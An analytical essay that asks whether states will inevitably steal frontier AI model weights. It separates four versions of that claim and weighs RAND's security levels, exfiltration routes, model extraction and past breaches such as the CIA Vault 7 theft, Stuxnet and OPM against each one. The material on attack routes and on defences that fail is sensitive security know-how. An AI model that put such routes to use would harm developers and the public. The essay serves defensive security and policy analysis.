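# Will states inevitably steal frontier AI weights? Four versions of the claim and what the evidence shows about each

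## Four claims in one sentence, and what would prove or refute each

The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, store each model as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. These models are useful to armies and intelligence services as well as to ordinary customers, so people who work on AI policy ask whether a private company can keep the weights from a foreign state that badly wants them. A common answer is that determined states will steal them whatever the developers do.

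That answer can mean at least four things: no defence could ever work; a defence could work but would ruin any company that paid for it; the companies have no working defence today; or theft is bound to happen eventually. Evidence for one can be irrelevant to another, and a government that believed the first would spend quite differently from one that believed the third.

### Weights, and what counts as stealing them

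A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The multipliers in that arithmetic are the model weights. Over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips, the developer's training software slightly adjusts each weight to improve the model's output. The weights store what the model learns.

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American policy research organisation. The report singled out the weights because they combine all the expensive ingredients of a model: computing power, data and the developer's improvements to the training method. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of that. According to RAND, the thief needs only the model's architecture and computing power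 for inference, which means running the finished model. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is the layout the weights fit into, and the thief may be able to infer it from their structure. The developer's monitoring runs on its own servers, so it would not cover the stolen copy. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, by Banerjee, adds that the thief could fine-tune the model to remove its safety guardrails.

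Theft here means exfiltration, which is moving the weights out of the developer's control without permission, by any route. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND lists 38 routes in nine categories, from software flaws and bribed employees to armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND's scope is slightly wider because it also covers mimicry, and its list includes distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's answers. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities but none of its weights, so it falls outside the claim. So does using a model through a stolen account, which ends when the developer closes the account.

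Stealing know-how is also different from stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a training technique can leak through a brief conversation, while weights are a discrete digital object that a company can hold in one place. RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to spot or block.

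However, the weights in this debate have to be in use. Customers expect to reach the model over the internet at all hours, and researchers work on it daily, which makes the weights much harder to protect than a disk locked in a safe.

### The attackers and the defences

RAND sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales in 2026 when they extended the work from weights to know-how.

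| Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical cases | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 can likely thwart most of these efforts |
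| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer means and real access | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations |
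| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, with state resources built up over decades | $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them |

The claim about determined states concerns the bottom row, OC5, which this report calls a top-priority operation. It involves roughly 1,000 people whose skills in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations are years ahead of anything public. They spend years and up to $1 billion on a single target. They also have infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications networks. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation and ten times the people. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few at OC5.

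The dollar figures can mislead because, as RAND warns, a state that already has the tools pays far less for one more attack than it would cost to develop them from scratch. The five levels are points on a continuum of attacker capability, and each includes everything the levels below it can do.

The defences are also cumulative, with each level including the ones below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. From SL4 upward, RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, because a state may have a stock of zero-days, which are flaws that the vendor does not know about or has not fixed. At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

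RAND defines its attackers by headcount, time and budget, but says only that the defences would "likely" thwart them, and its wording for SL5 is weaker still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the safety policies in which developers cite these levels, argues that the levels are only partly quantitative because they have no probability attached. The definitions also don't specify how long a defence should hold. A system that keeps a state out for six months and one that keeps it out for ten years might both be described as "likely" to thwart it, and much of the dispute over whether theft is inevitable is about that difference.

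### The four versions

Let D be a defence, meaning the whole package of hardware, software, guards and working rules, that leaves the model usable for staff and customers. D can be any defence that engineers could build, including those that already exist. Let c(D) be the burden D places on the firm, in money and lost research time, and let B be the largest burden a private firm can bear while staying competitive.

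Then p(D, T) is the chance that a top-priority operation, once a state has launched it, steals the weights within T years. Any theft within one year is also a theft within two, so p can rise with T but never fall. p counts as low if it is below the risk the speaker would accept, and high otherwise. Three of the versions need a fixed period to make sense. We can use two years, though the logic does not depend on this choice.

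| Version | The claim | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | No usable defence, at any cost, would stop a top-priority operation | p(D, 2) is near 1 for every D |
| Cost | A working defence exists or could be built, but no private firm can bear its cost and stay competitive | p(D, 2) is low for some D, but only where c(D) is greater than B |
| Shortfall | Today's developers have not achieved a working defence | p(D, 2) is high for the D now in place |
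| Horizon | Theft becomes certain, or nearly so, given enough time | p(D, T) approaches 1 as T grows, for every D |

The cost claim has two parts: nothing within a firm's budget works, and something more expensive would. If the impossibility claim is true and every usable defence fails, then the first part is true and the second is false. A firm that spends only what it can afford must then be running a defence that fails, so the shortfall claim is true as well. Only the first part of the cost claim matters to a company deciding what to buy, but the second matters more to a treasury that could pay the difference.

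None of these steps works in reverse. A developer's present defences might fail even though it could afford better ones, either because it has neglected to buy them or because it has ordered them and is waiting. RAND expected some of the stronger measures to take years to put in place. In both cases the shortfall version is true and the cost version is false. If only a government-funded facility could protect the weights, the cost version is true and the impossibility version is false. Even the forward step from cost to shortfall has an exception, because a developer with a patron willing to cover its losses can spend more than B.

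The horizon version can be true even when the other three are false. Suppose a firm has installed a defence it can afford, and under continuous attack there is a 2 percent chance each year that the attacker steals weights not already stolen. Over two years, p is about 4 percent, and anyone who would accept that risk must call the impossibility, cost and shortfall versions false. Over a century, p rises to about 87 percent, and it keeps rising after that. If no possible defence can reduce the yearly chance to zero, the horizon version is true, even if the weights stay safe for as long as anyone cares about them.

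The impossibility version implies something very like the horizon version, because a probability of theft that is already near 1 after two years must stay near 1 over any longer period. The cost and shortfall versions don't imply this, because each is compatible with some better defence that would hold permanently.

### A sentence that joins two versions

People seldom keep the versions apart. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage half-jokingly calls those he disagrees with security doomers. He defines them as believing that nobody can protect AI systems from theft by a capable state, "or at least" that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it.

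The words before "or at least" are the impossibility version. The words after it are close to the cost version, but "isn't worth it" weighs the cost against the benefit, while the cost version weighs it against what a firm can survive. A defence might be well worth its price to a country and still bankrupt a company that paid for it alone.

The sentence fairly describes a camp, since many people hold one view and fall back on the other. But it is hard to pin down as a thesis, because a doomer needs only one half to be true and an opponent has to refute both. If an opponent presents a design that would keep the weights in, the doomer can shift the argument to what the design costs without conceding the first point.

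Brundage treats impossibility and cost separately. He writes that he has yet to see an argument for why a secure and useful system cannot exist, at least for weights. He concedes much of the doomers' case on cost, since he thinks companies already do the most they think they can afford and expects that to fall short of stopping sophisticated states. His definition also covers AI systems in general, and he suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much. He is therefore more or less a doomer about secrets but an optimist about weights.

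### Could steal and will steal

All four versions concern what happens once a state tries to steal the weights. The popular claim that states *will* steal them also requires that a state try. If a is the chance that a state launches a top-priority operation against a given set of weights, and p is the chance that such an operation succeeds, the chance that the weights are stolen this way is roughly a times p. With p at 90 percent and a at 30 percent, that is 27 percent, which is alarming but far from inevitable.

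The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* rightly treats the incentive to steal and the means to do so as separate questions. RAND's ratings partly combine them. Its experts scored how feasible each route of attack is for each class of attacker, and the scores reflect the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore mean that a state could not carry out the attack or that it would not bother. The scores are also generally for an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they don't estimate p for a frontier developer.

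States plainly spy on technology companies. War on the Rocks (2025) quotes former FBI director Chris Wray as saying that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, or about 730 a year. That figure covers all kinds of espionage, and an investigation doesn't show that the spying succeeded or was a top-priority operation. The figure makes a low value of *a* hard to believe for ordinary attempts. It is only weak evidence about *a* for OC5 operations, because there are only a handful of these and model weights have to compete for them with everything else a state wants to know.

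Banerjee's list of motives suggests that a state's reasons to steal a model depend heavily on which model it is. A state such as Russia would struggle to make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete on price. The weights reveal the architecture but little else about how to build the next model. If freely downloadable models trail the frontier by a couple of months, a stolen one gives the thief little extra. Banerjee thinks a model is worth stealing if its developer has not released it and it greatly speeds up AI research, since a lagging country could use it for its own research. A state might also be deterred by the diplomatic damage of exposure, or by the risk that the theft would prompt every laboratory to tighten security and leave the thief with a single chance, although he would not be surprised if there were many.

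The defence also changes a, which the simple product doesn't show. Brundage thinks good hardware and software could make stealing weights cost much more than recreating them, at which point a rational state would train its own model. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost about $1 billion, and he expected the cost of training runs to exceed that soon. But the more expensive a model is to train, the more a state can sensibly spend on stealing it.

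The claim also depends on whose weights it covers. A state that would accept any frontier model can target the weakest developer. If three developers each faced an independent 20 percent chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 49 percent. Someone who says that states will steal "frontier weights" may mean only that states will steal at least one developer's weights, which is a weaker and more plausible claim.

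### What would count as evidence

These claims are hard to test because thefts can go undetected or unreported. Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND, and many of the national security experts its researchers interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of a known theft is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, since it is equally consistent with a theft nobody noticed or no attempt at all.

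The shortfall version is the easiest to check, because it concerns particular companies at a particular date. Hired attackers can probe a system, auditors can compare it with RAND's benchmarks, and the companies can admit the gap themselves. If a company loses its weights to an OC3 gang, its defenses almost certainly wouldn't stop a state, because an OC5 operation can do everything the gang can. A clean record against criminals, however, shows little about p. To refute the version for a given company, a team with something like a state's skill and patience would have to attack in earnest and fail more than once. If the version is true, the company can fix the problem by installing the missing protections, though this is expensive. RAND generally advises getting one security level working properly before paying for the next, while starting early on anything that takes years to build.

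The impossibility claim covers every usable defence, including those nobody has built, so no number of breaches can establish it, since each shows only that one defence failed. Stronger support would come from a general argument that any machine that computes with the weights must leak them to a sufficiently able attacker, or from repeated failures by defenders who had unlimited budgets and made keeping the secret their first priority. Some of the experts RAND interviewed held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone. Such wide disagreement among specialists suggests that neither side has a decisive argument. One usable defence that held against a real top-priority effort would refute the impossibility claim, but it would be hard to know that the effort was real.

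If the impossibility version were true, the last and most expensive layers of security would not stop top-priority operations, though the cheaper layers would still stop criminals and most routine espionage. Developers and governments would have to plan for what to do after a theft, rely on deterrence between states, or decide not to train certain models.

Supporting the cost version requires both a design that would work and a credible account of why no company could adopt it and keep up with its rivals. The claim fails if the design wouldn't work at any price, which would be bad news, or if a company adopts it and stays competitive. The crux is B, which is not fixed. A security measure that slows one company's research hurts it because its rivals don't slow down. If all of them have to adopt the measure, much of the competitive disadvantage disappears, except against rivals abroad. The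 cost can also fall if governments pay for research that every developer can use, such as work on confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it. The cost version could therefore be true this year and false in five years, and those who believe it have good reason to press for common rules and public money rather than blame a single company for not acting alone.

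The horizon version is nearly unfalsifiable without a date. If the weights are still safe after ten years, a proponent can reply that ten years was not enough. Once someone attaches a number, such as an even chance of theft within three years, the record can count against the claim. In principle, it could be false even without a deadline. If the yearly chance of theft began at 2 percent and halved every year, the total chance would never reach 4 percent. Whether defenders can improve that fast against an attacker who is also improving is an empirical question, and probably a hard one. If the horizon version is true, the defenders' task is to delay theft until the weights matter less, because losing a model after its successors have overtaken it does much less harm than losing it in the week training ends.

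## RAND's 2024 finding that the highest security level was "currently not possible"

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5, the security level meant to withstand top-priority state operations, was "currently not possible". In context, the phrase mostly describes what a developer could buy and build in mid-2024. Quoted alone, it sounds as if a panel of specialists endorsed the impossibility version of the claim, but the specialists disagreed sharply about the highest levels.

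### How RAND reached its judgement

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) drew mainly on interviews with 32 people. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier developers, eight of them in security. The others were six government national security staff who specialised in information security, six prominent figures in the security industry, four independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two experts on insider threats. As a group, they knew the developers' daily work very well. Probably only a few had direct knowledge of top-priority operations, and those few could not have published most of it.

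The team then compiled its 38 routes to the weights and looked for a real attack that had used each one. When it found no public case, it kept a route if several experts said that secret cases existed, or if most of those who commented thought the attack was new but likely to work.

RAND then scored each route's feasibility, drawing on experts who gave ratings, commented on its drafts, and argued about them in person at workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each published score is roughly the middle of expert opinion, not a true average. The scores cover 20-percentage-point bands of probability, from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent).

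RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker directly closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. For example, a software flaw that lets an intruder run code on a company device counts if it opens a path towards the weights, but not if the device is a random one with no useful permissions. Each score is for a single operation by the most capable actor in its class, usually against an average technology company at SL1.

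On those terms, OC5 operations score 5 on 20 of the 38 routes, compared with nine for OC4 and two for OC3. The 20 include all five routes that work through people, from bribery to planting a job candidate. But these scores rate the chance of taking one step against an ordinary company, so they are weak evidence of the chance of completing every step against a heavily defended one.

A few scores are more informative because they are for attacks on a particular defence, and RAND assumed the target had that defence. RAND gives OC5 a 4 (60 to 80 percent) for getting digital access to a network with no outside connection, and a 3 (40 to 60 percent) for breaking into physically protected hardware. A defender who relies on a single barrier therefore has poor odds against OC5.

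The scores are rough even as summaries of opinion. RAND's main text counts eight routes that are feasible only for states, its summary has about a dozen, and the published table gives nine. The team also discarded any expert's score that known cases contradicted. That rule mostly pushes scores up, because one successful attack refutes an expert who called it infeasible, but years without a known attack don't refute an expert who called it easy. RAND worried more about underestimating what states can do, because it expected its list to miss methods that only states know about.

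Finally, the team turned the scores into a list of protections for each security level. It placed measures against each attack route in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. Breaking into protected hardware scores 1 for everyone up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so the countermeasures begin at SL4. The team then revised the lists through rounds of expert comment, without a strict formula. Nobody built a system to the SL5 list and attacked it. The list is an estimate of the minimum a developer would need, and it could be too short or longer than necessary.

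### What SL4 and SL5 require

By SL3, staff can no longer read or copy the weights directly. They work either through software that makes copying difficult or in a sealed room. SL4 and SL5 move the critical protections into hardware.

| Protection | SL4 | SL5 | Available in mid-2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Separate protected setups with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof modules that run the model but cannot output its weights | Isolated networks, yes; the modules, no |
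| Output | Hardware caps total output at, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size per year | No more than 50 gigabytes a month leaves an isolated network, by any means | Yes, for example cables with limited bandwidth |
| Protection while the model runs | Confidential computing, when available | Decrypted weights never leave the module | Only in an early form |
| Suppliers | Audited code on all hardware | In-house products or extremely reliable suppliers; formal proofs that key hardware is correct | Large gaps for AI chips and network cards |
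| Staff | About 100 people in security; reliability checks like those for US nuclear weapons personnel | Armed guards; nobody works on the system alone | Largely, though some support must come from government |
| Independent layers | Four | Eight | A matter of design |

The missing modules were the biggest obstacle. Companies already use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store and use a cryptographic key without ever revealing it. Nevo and colleagues wanted a similar device for weights that would answer prompts and allow limited fine-tuning, with hardware that prevented anything else, but they knew of none. They also left hard questions open, such as how the devices would share weights during training, how a developer would copy a model to more of them when demand rose, and how to stop someone reconstructing the weights from the device's outputs. RAND expected every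 model in service to run on such modules. Without them, a developer could lock its weights in an isolated room but could not serve customers at SL5.

Confidential computing was further along. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and the key exists only inside a protected part of the chip. That part runs only approved code, which decrypts the weights, computes an answer and releases only that answer. The experts strongly agreed that developers should adopt it. But in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the report's lead author, warned that people were treating it as a complete solution. Nvidia's H100 was then the only AI chip that supported it, and Nvidia had not tried to defend the chip against physical attack. Confidential computing alone also doesn't stop side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical clues such as power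 use or timing.

RAND asks for eight layers because it expects each one to fail sometimes. It counts a layer as independent only if that layer should hold after all the others have failed. If a top-priority operation had, for illustration, a 70 percent chance of beating any one layer, it would get through four independent layers about 24 percent of the time and through eight about 6 percent of the time. If one corrupt supplier could open three of the eight at once, those three would count as one, leaving the defender with six layers and doubling the attacker's chance to about 12 percent. A defender could therefore build a system that usually holds from layers that can each be beaten, as long as the layers are independent.

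The cap on output shows how burdensome this might be. For a one-terabyte model, an annual cap of 5 percent of the model's size is 50 gigabytes. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits a day, or 12.5 gigabytes. At that rate, it would use up the year's allowance in four days. A developer would need about 90 separate protected setups to carry that traffic, assuming each has its own allowance. RAND said the right threshold needed more research. Its experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others called them both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

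### Reading the verdict

In a less often quoted sentence, RAND (2024) also judged that nobody could currently defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state "using off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". It concluded that several of the SL5 measures still had to be developed, but said it had left out any that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. Its summary suggested that developing and deploying the critical measures might take about five years.

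RAND's list is modest evidence against the impossibility version, because a protection that takes five years to develop is not impossible. It is only modest evidence because the list is still a plan, and RAND was probably too optimistic about it. The open questions about the modules look a lot like research questions, and RAND itself called for more research and development before SL5 could cover models in service.

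The definition of SL5 also requires less than its reputation suggests. A system that stopped three in four top-priority operations would fit the wording "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most". Such a system would make the impossibility version false, because the chance of theft would be well below 1. But few governments would call a one-in-four chance of losing the weights low, so the system might not count as a working defence. The risk would also grow if several states tried, or if one state tried repeatedly. Four independent attempts, each with a one-in-four chance of success, would carry a 68 percent chance of at least one theft. The definition thus gives the horizon version some support, though RAND did not estimate how often such attempts would come.

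RAND's finding most strongly supports the shortfall version, as of mid-2024. No developer could have installed the parts of the SL5 list that did not yet exist, and RAND stated that protecting internet-facing models from the most capable attackers was not yet feasible. Nevo added that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the developers he thought took security most seriously. He calculated that if a chief executive is 98 percent sure that each of 50 employees won't leak the weights, and their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is about 36 percent.

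RAND did not estimate what SL5 would cost. It did warn that the upper levels would require significant sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and it doubted that the work would happen unless someone pushed for it. It also wrote that reaching SL5 would likely require help from the national security community, including advice on resisting advanced physical attacks, a short list of suppliers the government trusts, and counterintelligence support for staff. A company with unlimited funds couldn't buy this help from a government unwilling to provide it. RAND's finding therefore partly supports the claim that a private firm cannot reach SL5 alone, but the cost version of the claim is wrong about the reason if it treats the problem as purely one of budgets.

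### How much the experts' opinions can prove

The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and the first two security levels, and agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking. They disagreed about physical intrusion, supply chains and human spies, where a leading state differs most from a criminal gang. They also disagreed about staff access. Some insisted that the weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

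Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough against everyone, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND did not publish how many held either extreme view or what their jobs were. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the pessimists were mainly government staff, whose view might rest on secret operations that nobody else had seen, or mainly AI company staff, whose view would deserve less weight.

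Secret experience of state hacking still would not show that no system could ever withstand it. Even a veteran who knows of fifty breached targets has only weak evidence about a module nobody had built, or about eight independent layers designed from the start to protect one very large file.

In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said past breaches clearly showed that standard industry practice is not enough. But he thought the claim that no defence can stop states "slightly overstates it", because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. For him, the real uncertainty was what a defender needs if it can't do everything physically possible because it also has an organisation to run. On this view, the question is how much security a developer can sustain, rather than whether stopping states is possible.

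One part of the dispute does concern a general limit on defence. Customers have to receive answers, and every answer carries a little information about the weights, so no defence can stop the leak completely. Recovering weights this way is called model extraction. The experts' assessments of it ranged from trivial to mathematically impossible, and RAND scored it 3 for OC5. The best argument against it is that nobody can recover 10 trillion bits of weights from a billion bits of answers.

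Nevo found that argument strong but not conclusive. A model can still work reasonably well when its weights keep only four of every 16 bits. Many models also consist of several sub-models, and a thief might want only one in eight. Together these reductions would cut 10 trillion bits to about 300 billion, and ChatGPT was producing at least 100 billion a day. A thief who could secretly collect a modest share of that traffic for a couple of months would have enough bits. They would still need a method for turning the answers back into weights, and Nevo said he didn't know whether one was possible. This is the closest RAND's evidence comes to showing that any model in use must leak, but it is far from enough to show that.

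### How the finding travelled

Writers who repeated RAND's verdict generally kept the word "currently" but dropped other qualifications. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* quoted RAND's sentence about internet-facing models in full, including "currently", and called the five-year estimate the more worrying part. The estimate is worrying for a developer with valuable weights to protect now, but it fits poorly with the impossibility version of the claim because it implies that engineers can solve the problem.

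In 2025 The Cipher Brief published an opinion piece that closely followed RAND's wording. It kept "currently" and the restriction to today's commercial products, but it broadened RAND's "determined and capable state actor" to "nation states" and strengthened "not currently feasible" to "currently impossible". It attributed the view to "some experts" and used it to argue that the government should help developers, which would make little sense if no defence could work. In 2026 Anthropic also quoted RAND's verdict to explain why it would not promise the highest level of security on its own.

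*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 would take perhaps five years of research and development and a massive investment, rather than calling it "not possible". It places most developers at SL2 or SL3 and describes the problem as tractable if companies and governments work together. This combines the shortfall version with something close to the cost version, and rejects the idea that securing weights is impossible.

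The definition of SL5 has changed more than RAND's verdict on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) described SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations". This leaves out RAND's "be claimed to" and "most", so SL5 now sounds as if it might stop all such operations, although RAND had expected it to fail against some. The draft, from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers, aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, which roughly matches RAND's five years.

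Some of the missing hardware was still unavailable in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to the H100's generation, still relied on the host computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial chip makers still did not plan for physical attacks. They were also unsure whether private companies could vet their staff well enough without government involvement. Five months later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed SL5 sites that developers could build with proven technologies to run trained models, though the sites' restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

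## Breaches of intelligence agencies and other guarded targets

People who think that no defence can stop a leading state usually argue from history. RAND lists severe breaches at several American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, American nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. In explaining why doomerism appeals to people, Brundage adds the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which lost millions of security-clearance applications to Chinese hackers. The argument is that if organisations like these can't keep attackers out, an AI company certainly can't.

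The strength of that reasoning depends on how well each target was defended and whether the attackers did anything like copying terabytes out of a system in use.

### The NSA and CIA hacking tools

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In *Equation*, the security company Symantec counted around 4,000 files in the first release, mainly scripts, configuration files and programs for breaking into routers and firewalls. The compressed archive was 256 megabytes, about 1/4,000 the size of a one-terabyte model.

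Outsiders still don't know how long the theft took or which defences the thief had to beat. The Lawfare article *NSA and the No Good, Very Bad Monday* weighed two explanations: either someone had broken into the NSA's internal systems, or the agency had carelessly left the files on an outside machine it used for attacks. If the second is correct, the theft shows little about the defences of the NSA's internal systems.

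The NSA's defences had known gaps. After the contractor Edward Snowden leaked surveillance documents in 2013, the agency started Secure the Net, a programme of 40 measures. The Defense Department Inspector General audited some of them in 2016 and concluded that the programme "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats", according to Federal Times. Government Executive (2017) reported that the agency had not consistently secured its server racks.

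The CIA's loss was much larger, and the thief was an employee, Joshua Schulte, who wrote hacking tools for the agency. According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, the CIA caught him granting himself administrator rights over a project he no longer worked on, removed the developers' administrator rights and warned him. But he had secretly left an administrator session open. On 20 April 2016, after the other developers had gone, he used it to break into the backups, copy the entire archive of tools and delete hundreds of log files. The CIA noticed almost a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material.

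The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the agency's day-to-day security "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, and the network had no effective controls on removable drives and no monitoring of user activity. The network still met every CIA requirement of the time.

The investigators put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is several times the size of a frontier model, but the amount that reached WikiLeaks was probably much nearer the lower one. The Justice Department says Schulte had sent the files by 5 May, 15 days after the theft. Sending 34 terabytes in that time would have required a steady 210 megabits per second from a home computer running anonymising software, compared with about 1 megabit per second for 180 gigabytes.

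Schulte probably did not get the network's "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools and their source code. The CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. The folder was better protected, its size of several terabytes made it harder to export, and WikiLeaks had been publishing older versions of tools when Gold contained newer ones. This is relevant to weights because size and somewhat better protection may have saved the best material even on a badly run network. However, an employee acting alone on one evening is a far weaker adversary than a top-priority operation, which could come back every night for a year.

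### Natanz, the personnel office and Google

The attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is the pessimists' strongest evidence, because it was something close to a top-priority operation against a target that Iran had tried hard to protect. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reasoned that the Stuxnet malware must have entered on a removable drive, perhaps carried by an unwitting employee. It took over the equipment that set the centrifuges' speed. In one attack sequence, it drove the motors from their normal 1,064 cycles per second towards 1,410, close to the point at which the rotors fly apart, and kept this up for 15 minutes with the warning systems switched off. The next attack came 27 days later.

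In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692. Albright and colleagues suspected that Stuxnet had damaged them but could not be certain. Two months later they called its effect significant, though Iran had gone on stockpiling enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Symantec found that Stuxnet was being developed as early as November 2005, so if it did cause the damage, the operation took about four years to break roughly 12 percent of the machines.

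The Natanz attack shows that cutting a network off from the internet will not, on its own, keep a leading state out. But stealing weights means getting terabytes out, while the Natanz attackers needed only to get a small program in. Some secrets probably left Natanz first, since Albright and colleagues noted that Stuxnet's creators would have needed details of the plant's equipment that even international inspectors lacked, but a list of components is tiny. A removable drive can carry files out as well as in, so the size of the weights helps only if the defender also controls drives and limits output. RAND gives the example of a cap that lets out 5 percent of the weights' size each year. If that cap held, an intruder would need 20 years to take a full copy, or five after compressing the weights to a quarter of their size.

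The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had much weaker defenses. The House Oversight Committee's staff report *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated recommendations from their own inspector general. OPM did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. Requiring it would have stopped the attackers' continued access, according to the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

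The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known intrusion into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to July 2012. In March 2014 an outside party alerted OPM to an intruder. OPM decided to monitor the intruder, who meanwhile copied documents describing the systems that held background investigations. On 7 May an attacker logged in with a contractor's credentials. OPM expelled the intruder it was monitoring on 27 May but didn't notice the access gained on 7 May, and that summer the attackers took the background investigation files. They took personnel records in December 2014 and fingerprints in March 2015. OPM discovered the theft in April 2015, 33 months after the first known intrusion. By the count of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the attackers had taken 4.2 million personnel files, background investigations on 21.5 million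 people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

Of these targets, Google most resembles an AI developer. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reports that the company detected a highly sophisticated attack from China in mid-December 2009. The attackers stole intellectual property and also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google did not say how much they took, how long they had access or which defences they got past.

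Google believed that a primary goal of the attackers was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said they got into only two accounts and saw subject lines and details such as the creation date, but no message contents. If that is right, the same intrusion succeeded against one kind of secret and mostly failed against another. Google's report was early, and the company had an interest in reassuring its users, so it deserves some caution.

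### From famous breaches to every defence

These cases show that even rich or secretive organisations get breached. The CIA's breached network had passed the agency's own certification, so a company's claim to take security seriously is weak evidence that its weights are safe.

These breaches don't show that every defence fails. The thieves who took data from OPM and the CIA didn't have to beat a strong defence. Intruders got into OPM with a contractor's credentials, and a disgruntled developer stole the CIA's data. Of the five targets, only Natanz clearly pitted a leading state's best effort against a determined defender, and that attack was sabotage, not theft.

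A pessimist can reply that if even intelligence agencies let their defences slip, a defence that is strong on paper will not stay strong in practice for long. The CIA's explanation fits this reply, because its investigators wrote that staff had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing their own systems. The staff were under pressure to meet urgent needs, and AI developers racing one another are under similar pressure.

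This is a good argument for the shortfall version. It also gives some support to the cost version if we count lost speed as a cost, though the CIA could presumably have monitored its users and still done its job. It does little to support the impossibility version, because an organisation that neglects a defence has not tested it. If neglect is the problem, outside inspection or hardware that staff can't switch off might fix it.

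### What a list of breaches leaves out

Any list of famous breaches is a biased sample, with two biases that have opposite effects. One is that successful defences go unreported. A state that spends years failing to get into a network keeps quiet about it, and the defender may never know, so a list of breaches makes defence look more hopeless than it is.

However, many thefts never come to light. RAND's interviewees said the same of top-level state attacks, although some of those may have failed. The CIA admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead of a publisher, it might still have been unaware of the loss in October 2017, 18 months after the theft. It said this was also true of most of the data on similar systems.

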